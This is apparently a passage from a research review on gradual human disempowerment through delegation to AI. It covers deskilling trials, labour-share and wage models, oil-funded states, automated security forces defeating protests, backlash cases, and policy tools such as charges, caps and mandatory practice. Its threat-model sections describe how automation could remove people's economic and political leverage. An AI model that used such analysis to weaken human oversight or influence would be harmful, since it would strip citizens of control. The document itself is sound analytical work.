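In the best-known experiment on this question, run in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, nearly a thousand students practised mathematics with one of two GPT-4 tutors or without AI (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the experiment covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions. One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT and raised practice grades by 48%. The other, which had instructions designed to protect learning, raised them by 127%. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had access. The protective version largely avoided this harm.

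Park and colleagues calculated a rate of forgetting from that 17%. But the figure compares students who used AI with classmates who didn't, not with their own earlier ability, so they may have learned less rather than forgotten anything. In a society that delegates to AI, forgetting affects today's experts, while a failure to learn shows up only as those experts retire.

Newer trials found effects in the same direction over short periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 191 of 354 people to use an AI assistant on fraction problems, then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems. The AI group did worse and gave up more easily. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of such trials, puts the deficit across all 1,222 participants in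 the team's trials at about 0.42 standard deviations, which would place the average AI user at roughly the 34th percentile of people without AI. Because the test came so soon after the AI was removed, the results cannot distinguish lost skill from lost patience.

How people use AI seems to matter a great deal. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, the harm fell mostly on people who asked for solutions instead of hints. The same overview describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. People who used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most. The researchers didn't assign people to a style of use in either trial, so more motivated learners may have chosen the better style. But the two tutors in Turkey differed by design, and their results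 support Battu's distinction between AI that replaces people's own thinking and AI that prompts it.

Evidence from working professionals comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced such a system. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study had no randomised comparison, so a change in patients or season could explain part of the drop.

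A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors, the share fell from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI and was 27.2% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its initial rate.

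Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the findings conflict because the Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations while working without it in others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. But Pedersen and colleagues never tested their doctors unaided during the phase with AI, so the results cannot show whether their skill declined and then recovered or never declined. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them performed very few examinations in the last phase, in one case only 14.

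Other colonoscopy studies also show little sign of lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline after AI was introduced. In a retrospective comparison of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that those who had trained with AI performed better afterwards. But the AI in these studies marks spots on a screen and leaves most of the examination to the doctor, so we can infer little from these results about jobs in which AI agents do the whole task.

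### Neither dose nor recovery

None of these experiments assigned people to several amounts of AI use over a long period and compared the skill they had left, so nobody can tell whether skill declines evenly as use increases or drops suddenly at some level of use. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It randomly varied the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles. Afterwards, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items per minute on their own, against 3.86 for those who had not. But people chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard had more reason to do so.

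Comparing studies of different lengths gives only weak evidence against a harm that builds up with time. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found that the effect on learning didn't differ significantly with the length of AI use. But it covers learning outcomes in general, not specifically what students can do without AI, and it may have included too few long studies to reveal a difference.

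The evidence on recovery is just as limited. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* summarises a trial by Barcaui with 120 participants, in which people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points below the others on a surprise test 45 days later. This shows that a deficit can last for weeks, but a single test cannot show whether it was shrinking. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that the recent short trials do not establish lasting loss of skill, and cites one experiment that found no later deficit.

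The models depend on measurements that are missing. The Polish doctors kept about 79% of their earlier detection rate, but three months of data cannot show whether their skill stopped falling there. If it did, and the other values in Frigerio and colleagues' simplified theory were realistic, adoption would have no threshold, because the doctors would stay above the 73% mark. If their skill kept falling and dropped below that mark, a threshold would be possible.

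Battu proposes a more informative experiment, comparing groups that now use AI equally but relied on it to very different degrees in the past. If performance on unfamiliar tasks depended only on current use, the model would not need its central idea of a stock of capacity. If the groups that had relied on AI more did worse, and targeted retraining closed the gap, that would be evidence for hysteresis.

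Such an experiment could measure how individuals recover, but not how a whole profession collapses. Battu's threshold exists because mentors and institutional memory disappear along with individual skill. The Turkish students who did worse without GPT-4 still had their teachers, and the doctors in Norway worked in hospitals with many colleagues who could examine a patient unaided.

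## Whether economic and political influence fades or drops

People can keep all their skills and still lose influence if nobody needs those skills anymore. A strike works because the employer cannot produce without the strikers, and governments listen to taxpayers partly because they need the money. Whether influence fades gradually or drops suddenly therefore depends on how the need for people shrinks as AI takes over more of the work.

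That need has changed before. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, divides economic history by what was scarce. Land was scarce before the Industrial Revolution, and populations grew until most people earned barely enough to live on. Then machines multiplied faster than people, labour became the scarce input, and output in advanced countries grew about 20-fold, and wages rose with it. Korinek expects that labour will no longer be the scarce input if machines can do everything people do, because firms can always build more machines.

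### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of national income that goes to wages, salaries and benefits. It roughly measures how much an economy depends on its workers. In a simple model, machines can do some tasks and only people can do the rest. How labour's share changes over time then depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

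If the elasticity is 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), labour's share equals one minus the automated share of tasks, according to *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026). Automating another tenth of all tasks therefore lowers labour's share by ten percentage points.

If the elasticity is below 1, tasks are complements. A hospital with superb automated diagnosis but few nurses can treat only as many patients as the nurses can look after. Labour's share then depends on how plentiful machines are, as well as on how many tasks they can do. For an elasticity of 0.5, the production function that Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use gives

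*labour's share = (1 − a)² / ((1 − a)² + a²/k)*

where *a* is the automated share of tasks and *k* is the amount of machine input per unit of labour. The table is an illustration with *k* set at 100. Its last column gives the wage as a multiple of what people would earn with no automation.

| Automated tasks | Labour's share, elasticity 1 | Labour's share, elasticity 0.5 | Wage, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
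| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 99% | 4 |
| 90% | 10% | 55% | 31 |
| 95% | 5% | 22% | 19 |
| 99% | 1% | 1% | 1 |

When tasks are strong complements, automating the first half of them lowers labour's share of income by one percentage point, while going from 90% to 99% automation lowers it by 54 points. People remain the bottleneck through most of the process, so their work is valuable. But the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks, and at 99% they are no scarcer in their tasks than machines are in theirs. Wages peak at about 90% automation, when labour's share has already fallen to 55%, so workers who looked only at their pay would think they were doing best just before their share dropped sharply.

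This steep fall is reversible. The formula depends only on current conditions, so if people took back enough tasks to bring automation from 99% down to 90%, labour's share would return to 55%. At 95% automation, ten times as many machines would also raise labour's share, from 22% to 73%, because the remaining human tasks would again limit production. The loss becomes permanent only if something outside the formula, such as lost skill or lost political power, stops people from taking tasks back.

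The American record so far looks more like the case with strong complements. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that the automated share of tasks in US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. In 2023, labour therefore received 58% of the income for 19% of the tasks. The task estimate is shaky because it comes from asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic. Even if it is right, it cannot show how close the US is to the steep part of the curve.

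Kulveit and colleagues describe the US labour share as stable at around 60% for over a century, but Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, report that it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. They estimate that the falling share helped workers, accounting for about 16% of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019. This fits the upper rows of the table, where wages rise as the share falls. The estimate assumes competitive markets. If labour's share falls because a few firms have gained the power to overcharge, they expect wages to fall too.

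The fall could also stop by itself if automation creates new work for people. In the model from *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share dips as AI spreads, then settles at about 60% if new human tasks fully offset the automated ones, or about 40% if no new tasks appear.

### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh simulate what happens to wages on the way to AGI, meaning AI that can do every task people can do. Their simulations start with machines doing 61% of tasks and workers receiving 66% of income. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages and output keep growing at roughly today's pace. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three.

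They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of tasks machines cannot do. Wages collapse in this scenario too, but they start to recover from about the ninth year because the economy has built enough machines to make human labor scarce again. Someone who saw only the first few years could mistake this temporary loss for a permanent one.

If some tasks can never be automated, wages depend on the relative speed of automation, which makes labour more plentiful, and capital accumulation, which makes it scarcer. Korinek and Suh derive two thresholds for the speed of automation, which with their parameter values are 9% and 18% of the remaining tasks a year. Below 9%, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, wages fall to a floor and stay there.

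Labour's share of income fades evenly as automation speeds up, while wages drop only at a much higher speed. In the long run the share settles at 57% if automation proceeds at 1% a year and at 29% if it proceeds at 5%, and it goes to zero at 9% or more. Between 9% and the speed at which wages drop, people would keep getting richer while their share of income shrank towards zero, so their disempowerment would be purely relative. (For this range the paper gives a long-run share of 100%, but its own equations lead to zero.)

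The threshold for wages in this model is the speed of automation, so two societies that eventually automate the same tasks can end up with very different wages. The exact limits deserve little trust because they assume that people save 56% of what the economy produces. At a savings rate of 30%, the limits would fall to 2.5% and 5% a year.

Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. In the first, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, so capital cannot accumulate indefinitely. When this fixed input receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even with slow automation. In the second, society reserves some jobs for people, as it might with priests and judges, and enough of these jobs can keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Whether some tasks stay closed to machines is therefore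 partly a political choice, which people can make only while they still have political influence.

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) is more pessimistic about labour's share of income but more reassuring about wages. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which need not. Once AI can do everything and computing power is plentiful, machines do all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but they won't be paid more than it would cost to replace them with computers. As total computing power grows without limit, labour's share falls towards zero, even though people still have jobs.

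Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot end up lower than before AGI, because any group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as much as they used to. Wages could still collapse as they do in Korinek and Suh's simulations. His baseline is an economy with no computing power, which corresponds to the top row of the table. The wage is 1 in both that row and the bottom row, so workers could see wages rise to 31 and then lose nearly all of that gain without falling below his baseline. The argument weakens if the AI economy bids up the price of land or energy that the zone needs, although Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

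His chapter also shows that the same outcome can arrive gradually or in jumps. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task only when they can afford to, and wages change gradually. If know-how is scarce but computing power is already available, a breakthrough can suddenly make a task worthless to the workers who do it. Wages in an occupation always drop when AI becomes able to do its last remaining task, because workers have no other tasks in that occupation to move to.

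Jones and Tonetti show how little we can infer from present conditions about where automation will end. In one version of their model, machines eventually do every task and capital receives all income. In another, humans always do 3% of tasks, and capital's share falls to zero because those tasks limit total output. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth in the two versions is indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth explodes by around 2060 in the version with full automation.

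### States that need fewer willing people

Governments depend on their citizens for taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials who carry out the law. The historian Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that this dependence pushed rulers towards more inclusive institutions. A state has a reason to run schools if it needs skilled taxpayers, and to extend political rights if it needs a motivated army. If the profits of AI companies replaced wages as the main source of revenue, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens.

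If a government taxed wages and profits at the same rate, the share of its revenue that came from wages would equal labour's share of income. Its dependence on workers would then follow one of the two curves in the table. With strong complements, that dependence would barely change during the first half of automation. Near the end, the government would lose most of its fiscal reason to care about wage earners.

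States that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, are the closest thing to a test. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that a government becomes less answerable to the public when it can pay its elites and army without taxing the public. Autor and Kausik note that mineral-rich economies often have low labour shares of income, wide gaps in wealth and poor records on democratic freedom.

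Researchers disagree about whether oil causes this. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), found that states which relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and pointed to low taxes, generous public spending and well-funded security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on resources did not generally make them more authoritarian. Some oil states may have been undemocratic before they found oil. Norway, the usual counterexample, was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969. It shows that established institutions can survive a windfall, but its government has continued to rely on its citizens, whose wages it still taxes heavily.

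Other oil states also still needed some of their people. In late 1978 Iran's oil workers went on strike and cut off much of the shah's revenue. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and his government fell. Oil money had freed the state from relying on most taxpayers, but it still depended on oil workers and soldiers. An AI-run oil industry and an AI-run army would remove both dependencies, so a government could probably detach itself from its people further than oil states have.

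Security forces are also where influence is most likely to disappear at a threshold. Suppose a government has 50,000 soldiers and police and needs 20,000 of them to put down a protest. If 70% refuse to act against the protesters, only 15,000 are left and the order fails. If machines take over less than a quarter of the work, the government still needs more than 15,000 people, so the refusal still succeeds. Once machines do a quarter or more, the remaining 15,000 are enough to put down the protest, even though just as many people refuse.

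However, nobody knows in advance how many would refuse. If every figure from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the order has a 40% chance of failing without machines. That chance falls evenly as machines take over the work, to 10% when they do three quarters of it. A ruler considering a crackdown would see the risk fall a little with each purchase of equipment, but the protesters would discover on a single day that their influence had gone.

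A government that loses the cooperation of a tenth of its taxpayers loses roughly a tenth of its revenue, but an army that loses a tenth of its soldiers may still be able to do everything it could before. It is therefore more plausible that influence fades gradually for taxpayers and drops suddenly for soldiers and police. Officials are somewhere in between, since a single clerk can help a family by bending a rule, but a ministry stops only if most of its clerks walk out.

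### When one loss prevents the repair of another

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that people who lose economic influence could use politics to regain it, or the reverse. First, the links between the economy, state and culture can spread harm as easily as help, as when tobacco companies spent decades using money to shape laws and attitudes. Second, the incentives to replace people are similar in all three systems, so people are likely to lose influence in them at around the same time. Third, using a healthy system to rescue a failing one can overburden the healthy one.

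Their example of this last problem is redistribution. If AI takes over most paid work, the state could tax its profits and support everyone. Citizens would then rely on government payments for their income, and the government would no longer need their taxes. This would give the state economic leverage over the people who are supposed to control it. Similarly, a government that protected its citizens from harmful AI-made culture would gain more power over what they read and believe, including about the government itself.

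How much influence people lose depends heavily on how strongly the economic and political systems are linked. Suppose automation directly removes 10 of people's 100 points of economic influence and 10 of their 100 points of political influence, and each point lost in one system removes some fraction of a point in the other. If the fraction is 0.5, the losses reinforce each other but stop at 20 points in each system. At 0.8 they stop at 50, and at 0.9 people lose all 100. If politics depends on the economy but the economy doesn't depend on politics, the losses don't reinforce each other.

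Separate losses of economic and political influence can also produce a joint point of no return without any spiral. Suppose people need at least 40% of their old political influence to rebuild their economic influence, because they have to pass laws, and at least 40% of their old economic influence to rebuild their political influence, because they have to be able to strike or fund a campaign. If both fall from 100% by two points a year, both stand at 42% after 29 years, and people can still rebuild them. Two years later both stand at 38%, and people can rebuild neither. The ability to reverse the losses disappears abruptly, even though both declines are steady.

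Staggered losses would delay the point of no return. If political influence fell by only one percentage point a year, it would stay above 40% for 60 years, and voters could still undo the economic loss during that time. In this example, the point of no return comes only when the last system fails, so a society with one healthy institution has more room to recover than the average of its institutions suggests. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much political influence it takes to restore economic influence. But the example shows that smooth declines in wages, tax revenue and civic participation would not rule out a point of no return for all of them together.

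Owning capital may not preserve people's influence, even though shareholders receive income whether or not anyone needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues mention the argument that England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners also depend on the state, because they need courts and police to enforce their claims.

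### Backlash and reversal

Every link so far has made matters worse. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that gradual scenarios are typically one-sided in this way. He argues that they contain only reinforcing feedback and treat people as onlookers while their society slides towards catastrophe. Real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight over it.

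Jedlička describes several processes that could slow or reverse the loss of influence. Workers who expect to lose their jobs can strike, and those now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than workers whom automation displaced earlier. People also often resist something simply because they feel it limits their freedom. The European Union, which protects workers more strongly, may adopt AI on different terms from the United States or China, so a loss in one place need not become a loss everywhere. That would preserve the outside help a society needs to rebuild what it has lost, although Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that hold back may become weaker than those that do not.

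The criticism is fair about emphasis, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution mainly to explain how AI surveillance and automated forces could defeat them. But Jedlička does not show that resistance would win. He accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, that suppressed uprisings can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that the survival of past societies does not guarantee the survival of this one. His own list includes lock-in, where a choice becomes hard to undo once enough people have built on it.

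He also gives little support to the idea of smooth change. The "social singularity" of his title is a sudden break in society caused by the expectation alone of very powerful AI, possibly before such AI exists. Decades of steady delegation could end in an upheaval that few people foresaw. If he is right, the smooth curves are wrong because they omit abrupt recoveries as well as abrupt losses.

History offers some evidence that workers can delay mechanisation by resisting it, though they may be punished harshly. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, did not stop mechanisation. In the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines across southern England. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. But the riots did delay mechanisation, as farmers in many districts were slow to bring the machines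 back.

People have also halted or undone delegation to AI and other automated systems in recent years:

- **Hollywood scripts.** About 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Their new contract barred studios from crediting AI as a writer or making writers use it. They paid for it with almost five months of lost work, and many other people in the industry lost work too.
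- **Customer service at Klarna.** The Swedish payments company said in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 agents. In 2025 its chief executive conceded that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. It kept the chatbot, so this was a partial reversal, and customers bore some of the cost through worse service.
- **A call centre at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia.** In 2025 the bank cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice system, and reversed the decision within weeks when its staff could not keep up with the calls. The cost was small: some overtime and a public apology.
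- **Welfare debts in Australia.** From 2015 the government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to accuse welfare recipients of having been overpaid. It relied on a crude averaging of incomes, not on AI, but it replaced checks that officials used to make. The government abandoned the method in 2019 after legal challenges, gave up or repaid more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts, and later agreed to pay hundreds of millions more in compensation. A royal commission heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

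The bank reversed its decision within weeks and at little cost, while the Australian government took four years and did great harm in the meantime. Four cases are too few to establish that delay makes reversal more expensive, especially since a welfare system is much larger than a call centre, but they do show that delegation can be reversed.

These cases are much weaker evidence about whether people could reverse delegation later. The writers had leverage because the studios could not yet make films without them. The bank could keep experienced staff who had barely left, and the welfare recipients had lawyers and independent courts. Each reversal relied on the kind of influence that people would lose as delegation went further. Backlash may therefore check the early losses but be too weak to check later ones. In that case, the resistance Jedlička describes would itself create a threshold,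 at the level of delegation where it could no longer check the losses.

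## Policy targets under each view

On the continuous view, a government should discourage every step of delegation a little, whereas on the threshold view it should set a firm limit and can leave the early steps alone. Researchers have proposed policies of both kinds, but the choice also depends on what a government can measure and whether others will cooperate.

### Taxes, subsidies and reserved functions

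Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on the revenue that AI generates. Some of the money would go to the public and some would subsidise human participation in key sectors. The subsidy would give a firm a reason to keep a human bookkeeper whether AI does 5% or 95% of the country's bookkeeping, so it would discourage delegation at every step. They also suggest limits, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI systems owning assets. These limits protect particular functions but don't discourage delegation elsewhere.

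Sahoo would reserve some high-impact government decisions for people, on the grounds that people who stop deliberating lose the ability to do it. Sahoo would also constitutionally protect the budgets of institutions that work on preventing long-term problems, so that only a supermajority could change them. Sahoo accepts that both measures are wasteful. On the threshold view, the waste provides a safety margin, as it does when the invented housing office keeps twenty caseworkers although fifteen might be enough.

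Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. Each limit stops AI from producing something valuable, so the stricter it is, the more a firm gains by evading it. They also want to strengthen human influence directly, for example with AI delegates that argue for the interests of the people they represent, though that would be a further step of delegation.

A tax on AI revenue may be too weak to change much. Suppose AI handles a permit application for €1 and an official handles one for €30. A 10% tax adds ten cents to the AI's cost, and no office would rehire an official because of that. The tax would also raise little money, since it would take 290 taxed applications to cover the extra €29 for one handled by an official. The tax would matter more in jobs where people and AI cost about the same. It would also give the government a financial interest in further delegation, because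 tax revenue would grow with AI revenue.

Even the case for a tax depends on how competitive the AI industry is. In the model from *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026), AI-generated material lowers the quality of the data that later AI systems learn from. The best policy is a tax on AI if the industry is competitive, but a subsidy if a few firms dominate, because those firms overcorrect for the damage. AI companies need good data for their own products, but they have no comparable commercial reason to protect human influence.

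### When a price beats a cap

Economists often approach this choice through a result from Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator can set a price, such as a pollution tax, and let firms decide how much to pollute, or it can fix the quantity directly. If the regulator knew all the costs and benefits, both methods would give the same result. They differ when it doesn't know what compliance will cost. The average advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is then approximately

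*Δ = σ² (c − b) / 2c²*

Here *c* is how fast the cost of each additional unit rises, *b* is how fast its benefit falls, and *σ²* is the variance of the regulator's error about cost. A price is better than a fixed quantity if *c* is larger than *b*, and worse if *c* is smaller.

Suppose a government wants people to make 40% of the decisions on welfare benefits. At that level, leaving one more percentage point of decisions to people is expected to cost €40 million a year and is worth €40 million. Each further point costs €2 million more than the last. The actual cost per point is equally likely to be €10 million higher or €10 million lower than expected. The government can charge offices €40 million for each point they hand to AI, or it can fix the human share at 40%.

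| | Harm grows gradually | Harm grows steeply near the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of each further human point | €0.5 million | €8 million |
| Best human share if costs are high | 36% | 39% |
| Human share under the charge | 35% | 35% |
| Human share under the quota | 40% | 40% |
| Average yearly loss from using the charge | €1.25 million | €80 million |
| Average yearly loss from using the quota | €20 million | €5 million |

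When human work turns out to be expensive, the quota forces offices to spend far too much if harm grows gradually, and the charge lets them cut human work far too much if harm grows steeply. Weitzman mentions the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming, and concludes that it is unwise to "fool around" with prices in such cases.

People who believe in a point of no return have reason to want a cap only if they know roughly where it is. In the earlier example, the threshold could lie anywhere from 40% to 90% delegation. Seen from the start, each percentage point in that range carries the same 2% risk, so the expected benefit of holding back one more is constant. That makes *b* zero, and in this example the charge beats the quota by €25 million a year. A cap makes sense at the lower edge of the range, where the risk of the next percentage point jumps from zero to 2%. A government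 already past that edge may do better to charge for each further step, even if it is certain that a threshold exists.

Charges also have an advantage because many independent organisations delegate work to AI. Each compares the same charge with its own costs, so more of the human work stays where it is cheapest. The rule also applies to governments that react to one another. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that each does best by comparing its own costs and benefits, if their uncertainties are independent. But this comparison leaves out the harm a government's delegation causes abroad.

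Limits are easier to enforce than charges when delegation is hard to measure. Weitzman notes that a price is hard to use when a regulator can't measure an amount but can easily check whether someone has met a standard. An inspector can check whether a human judge heard a case, but can hardly work out what share of a firm's decisions AI made. Reserving some functions for humans may therefore be more practical even where the formula favours a charge. However, the inspection would not detect a judge who signs whatever the AI recommends.

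The choice of policy also depends on how fast delegation happens. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains why studies of climate policy favour taxes. Five or ten years of emissions add only a tiny fraction to the carbon dioxide already in the air, so each tonne does about the same damage within that time. Skills also disappear over many years, so the same argument applies to an economy that delegates slowly, but not to a government that hands over half its work in two years.

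### A moratorium, then a permanent cap

In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, accurate AI advice can make public knowledge collapse. The policy they derive from it lets a regulator add random noise to the advice. If the advice has precision *τ* and the noise has precision *κ*, users receive advice with precision 1/(1/*τ* + 1/*κ*). If both are 10, for example, the precision falls to 5.

Under this policy, the regulator first bans AI advice temporarily, so people have to learn for themselves and public knowledge recovers. It then allows AI again but permanently caps its accuracy. When very many people pool what they learn, the best cap approaches 1/*α* of the critical accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable, where *α* sets how steeply the cost of learning rises. Collapse is possible only if *α* is below 1.25, so the best cap is at least 80% of the critical accuracy. That leaves a safety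 margin of at most 20%, which is thin for a regulator that would have to guess the critical accuracy.

A moratorium succeeds only if public knowledge is still above the tipping point that would apply without AI. A society with enough knowledge can skip the moratorium and start with the cap. The summary for general readers, MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), omits this exception and describes both the moratorium and the cap as generally necessary.

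Acemoglu and colleagues measure the gain against a collapse in which people are no better off than with no information. They give no figure for a real economy. They also judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so a 200-year moratorium counts as no worse than a five-year one. That calculation gives no weight to patients who would go without good AI advice in the meantime. The result therefore identifies a good long-run outcome but doesn't establish whether it justifies the harm done during the transition.

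Even when *α* is above 1.25 and there is no tipping point, the model has a best level of AI accuracy. Beyond that level, each further improvement does more harm through lost public knowledge than good through better advice. A government that holds the continuous view could therefore also want to cap accuracy, if it accepts the model's doubtful assumption that advice is worthless to people without general knowledge.

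Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider a general cap on AI accuracy politically infeasible because no developer gains by making its own product worse, accuracy has too many dimensions to specify easily in law, and governments would struggle to verify one another's compliance. They see more hope in rules for particular professions, several of which already restrict how members give advice, and in warnings like those on medicines.

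There is also a moral objection to adding noise, because it means deliberately giving some patients worse advice. A regulator could instead require AI to give hints rather than answers, as the protective tutor did in the Turkish school experiment, which doesn't involve telling anyone anything false. Another option is to pool what people still learn more effectively, through public forums, professional networks and open archives. In the model, this always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, and it requires no restriction on AI. Kallel and El Louadi prefer this remedy too.

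### One day a week without AI

Park and colleagues simulated a rule that makes people do a fixed share of their tasks without AI. They set AI capability at 0.9, above their claimed threshold of 0.85, and measured human capability on a scale where 1 is full skill.

| Share of tasks without AI | Human capability | Gain over no rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 | |
| 10% | 0.218 | 37% |
| 20% | 0.305 | 92% |
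| 30% | 0.418 | 163% |
| 40% | 0.528 | 232% |

Park and colleagues' main result is that requiring practice 20% of the time, or one day in a five-day week, preserves 92% more capability than having no rule. But without the rule, people lose most of their skill, even though they get a little practice because AI is unavailable 5% of the time. The introduction says the 20% rule preserves the majority of human capability, but in the paper's own results people under that rule end up with less than a third of full skill. Only the 40% rule keeps capability above half.

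Park and colleagues estimate that working one day a week without AI would lower productivity by about 20% on that day, or 4% over the week. The loss would be far larger in a job where AI agents do the work of several people. Park and colleagues cite aviation as a precedent, because the US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that pilots fly manually more often when their workload is low.

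The same rule could fail in Battu's model, where capacity in the earlier example collapsed once exploration fell below 28.6%. If people explored only during required practice, a 20% rule would delay the collapse but not prevent it, while a 30% rule would just avoid it. If skill declines smoothly, policymakers can start with a modest rule and expect a modest benefit, but if there is a threshold, that rule may achieve nothing lasting.

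### Who cooperates when the threshold is uncertain

Limits on delegation also require cooperation, because a firm or country that holds back loses ground while others share the benefit. Milinski and colleagues studied this problem with a game about climate change in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group paid in at least €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise they risked losing it all.

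Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. A player who paid a fair share would keep €20, whereas one who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. So it made sense to let the group fail at 10% risk but not at 90%, yet half the groups facing a 90% risk failed even though everyone knew exactly where the threshold was.

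*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that, in a different game, the fear of crossing a known threshold made successful cooperation almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold's location mattered.

*Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared gradual with abrupt harm directly. In Magdeburg, 300 students played one of three versions of a game in groups of ten, with ten groups per version. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and each chip bought earned every member of the group €0.05. In two versions, each player also lost €15 if the group bought too few chips. Before buying, the players made non-binding announcements of what they intended to buy.

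| | No threshold | Threshold somewhere from 100 to 200 | Threshold known to be 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best total for the group | 100 chips | 200 chips | 150 chips |
| Average total | 49 chips | 77 chips | 151 chips |
| Players who bought at least what they had pledged | 33% | 18% | 98% |
| Groups that avoided the €15 loss | (no such loss) | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The uncertain threshold made people contribute over 50% more than they did with no threshold, so a warning about a possible point of no return may do some good. But the groups facing the uncertain threshold needed to contribute much more than that, and they fell further short of their best total than the groups with no threshold did.

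Once a group has bought 100 chips, each additional €1 chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. This saves its buyer €0.15 on average, plus the usual €0.05, so the buyer loses €0.80 even though the group as a whole gains €2. If everyone instead knows that the threshold is 150 and the group has 149 chips, the next chip saves its buyer €15.

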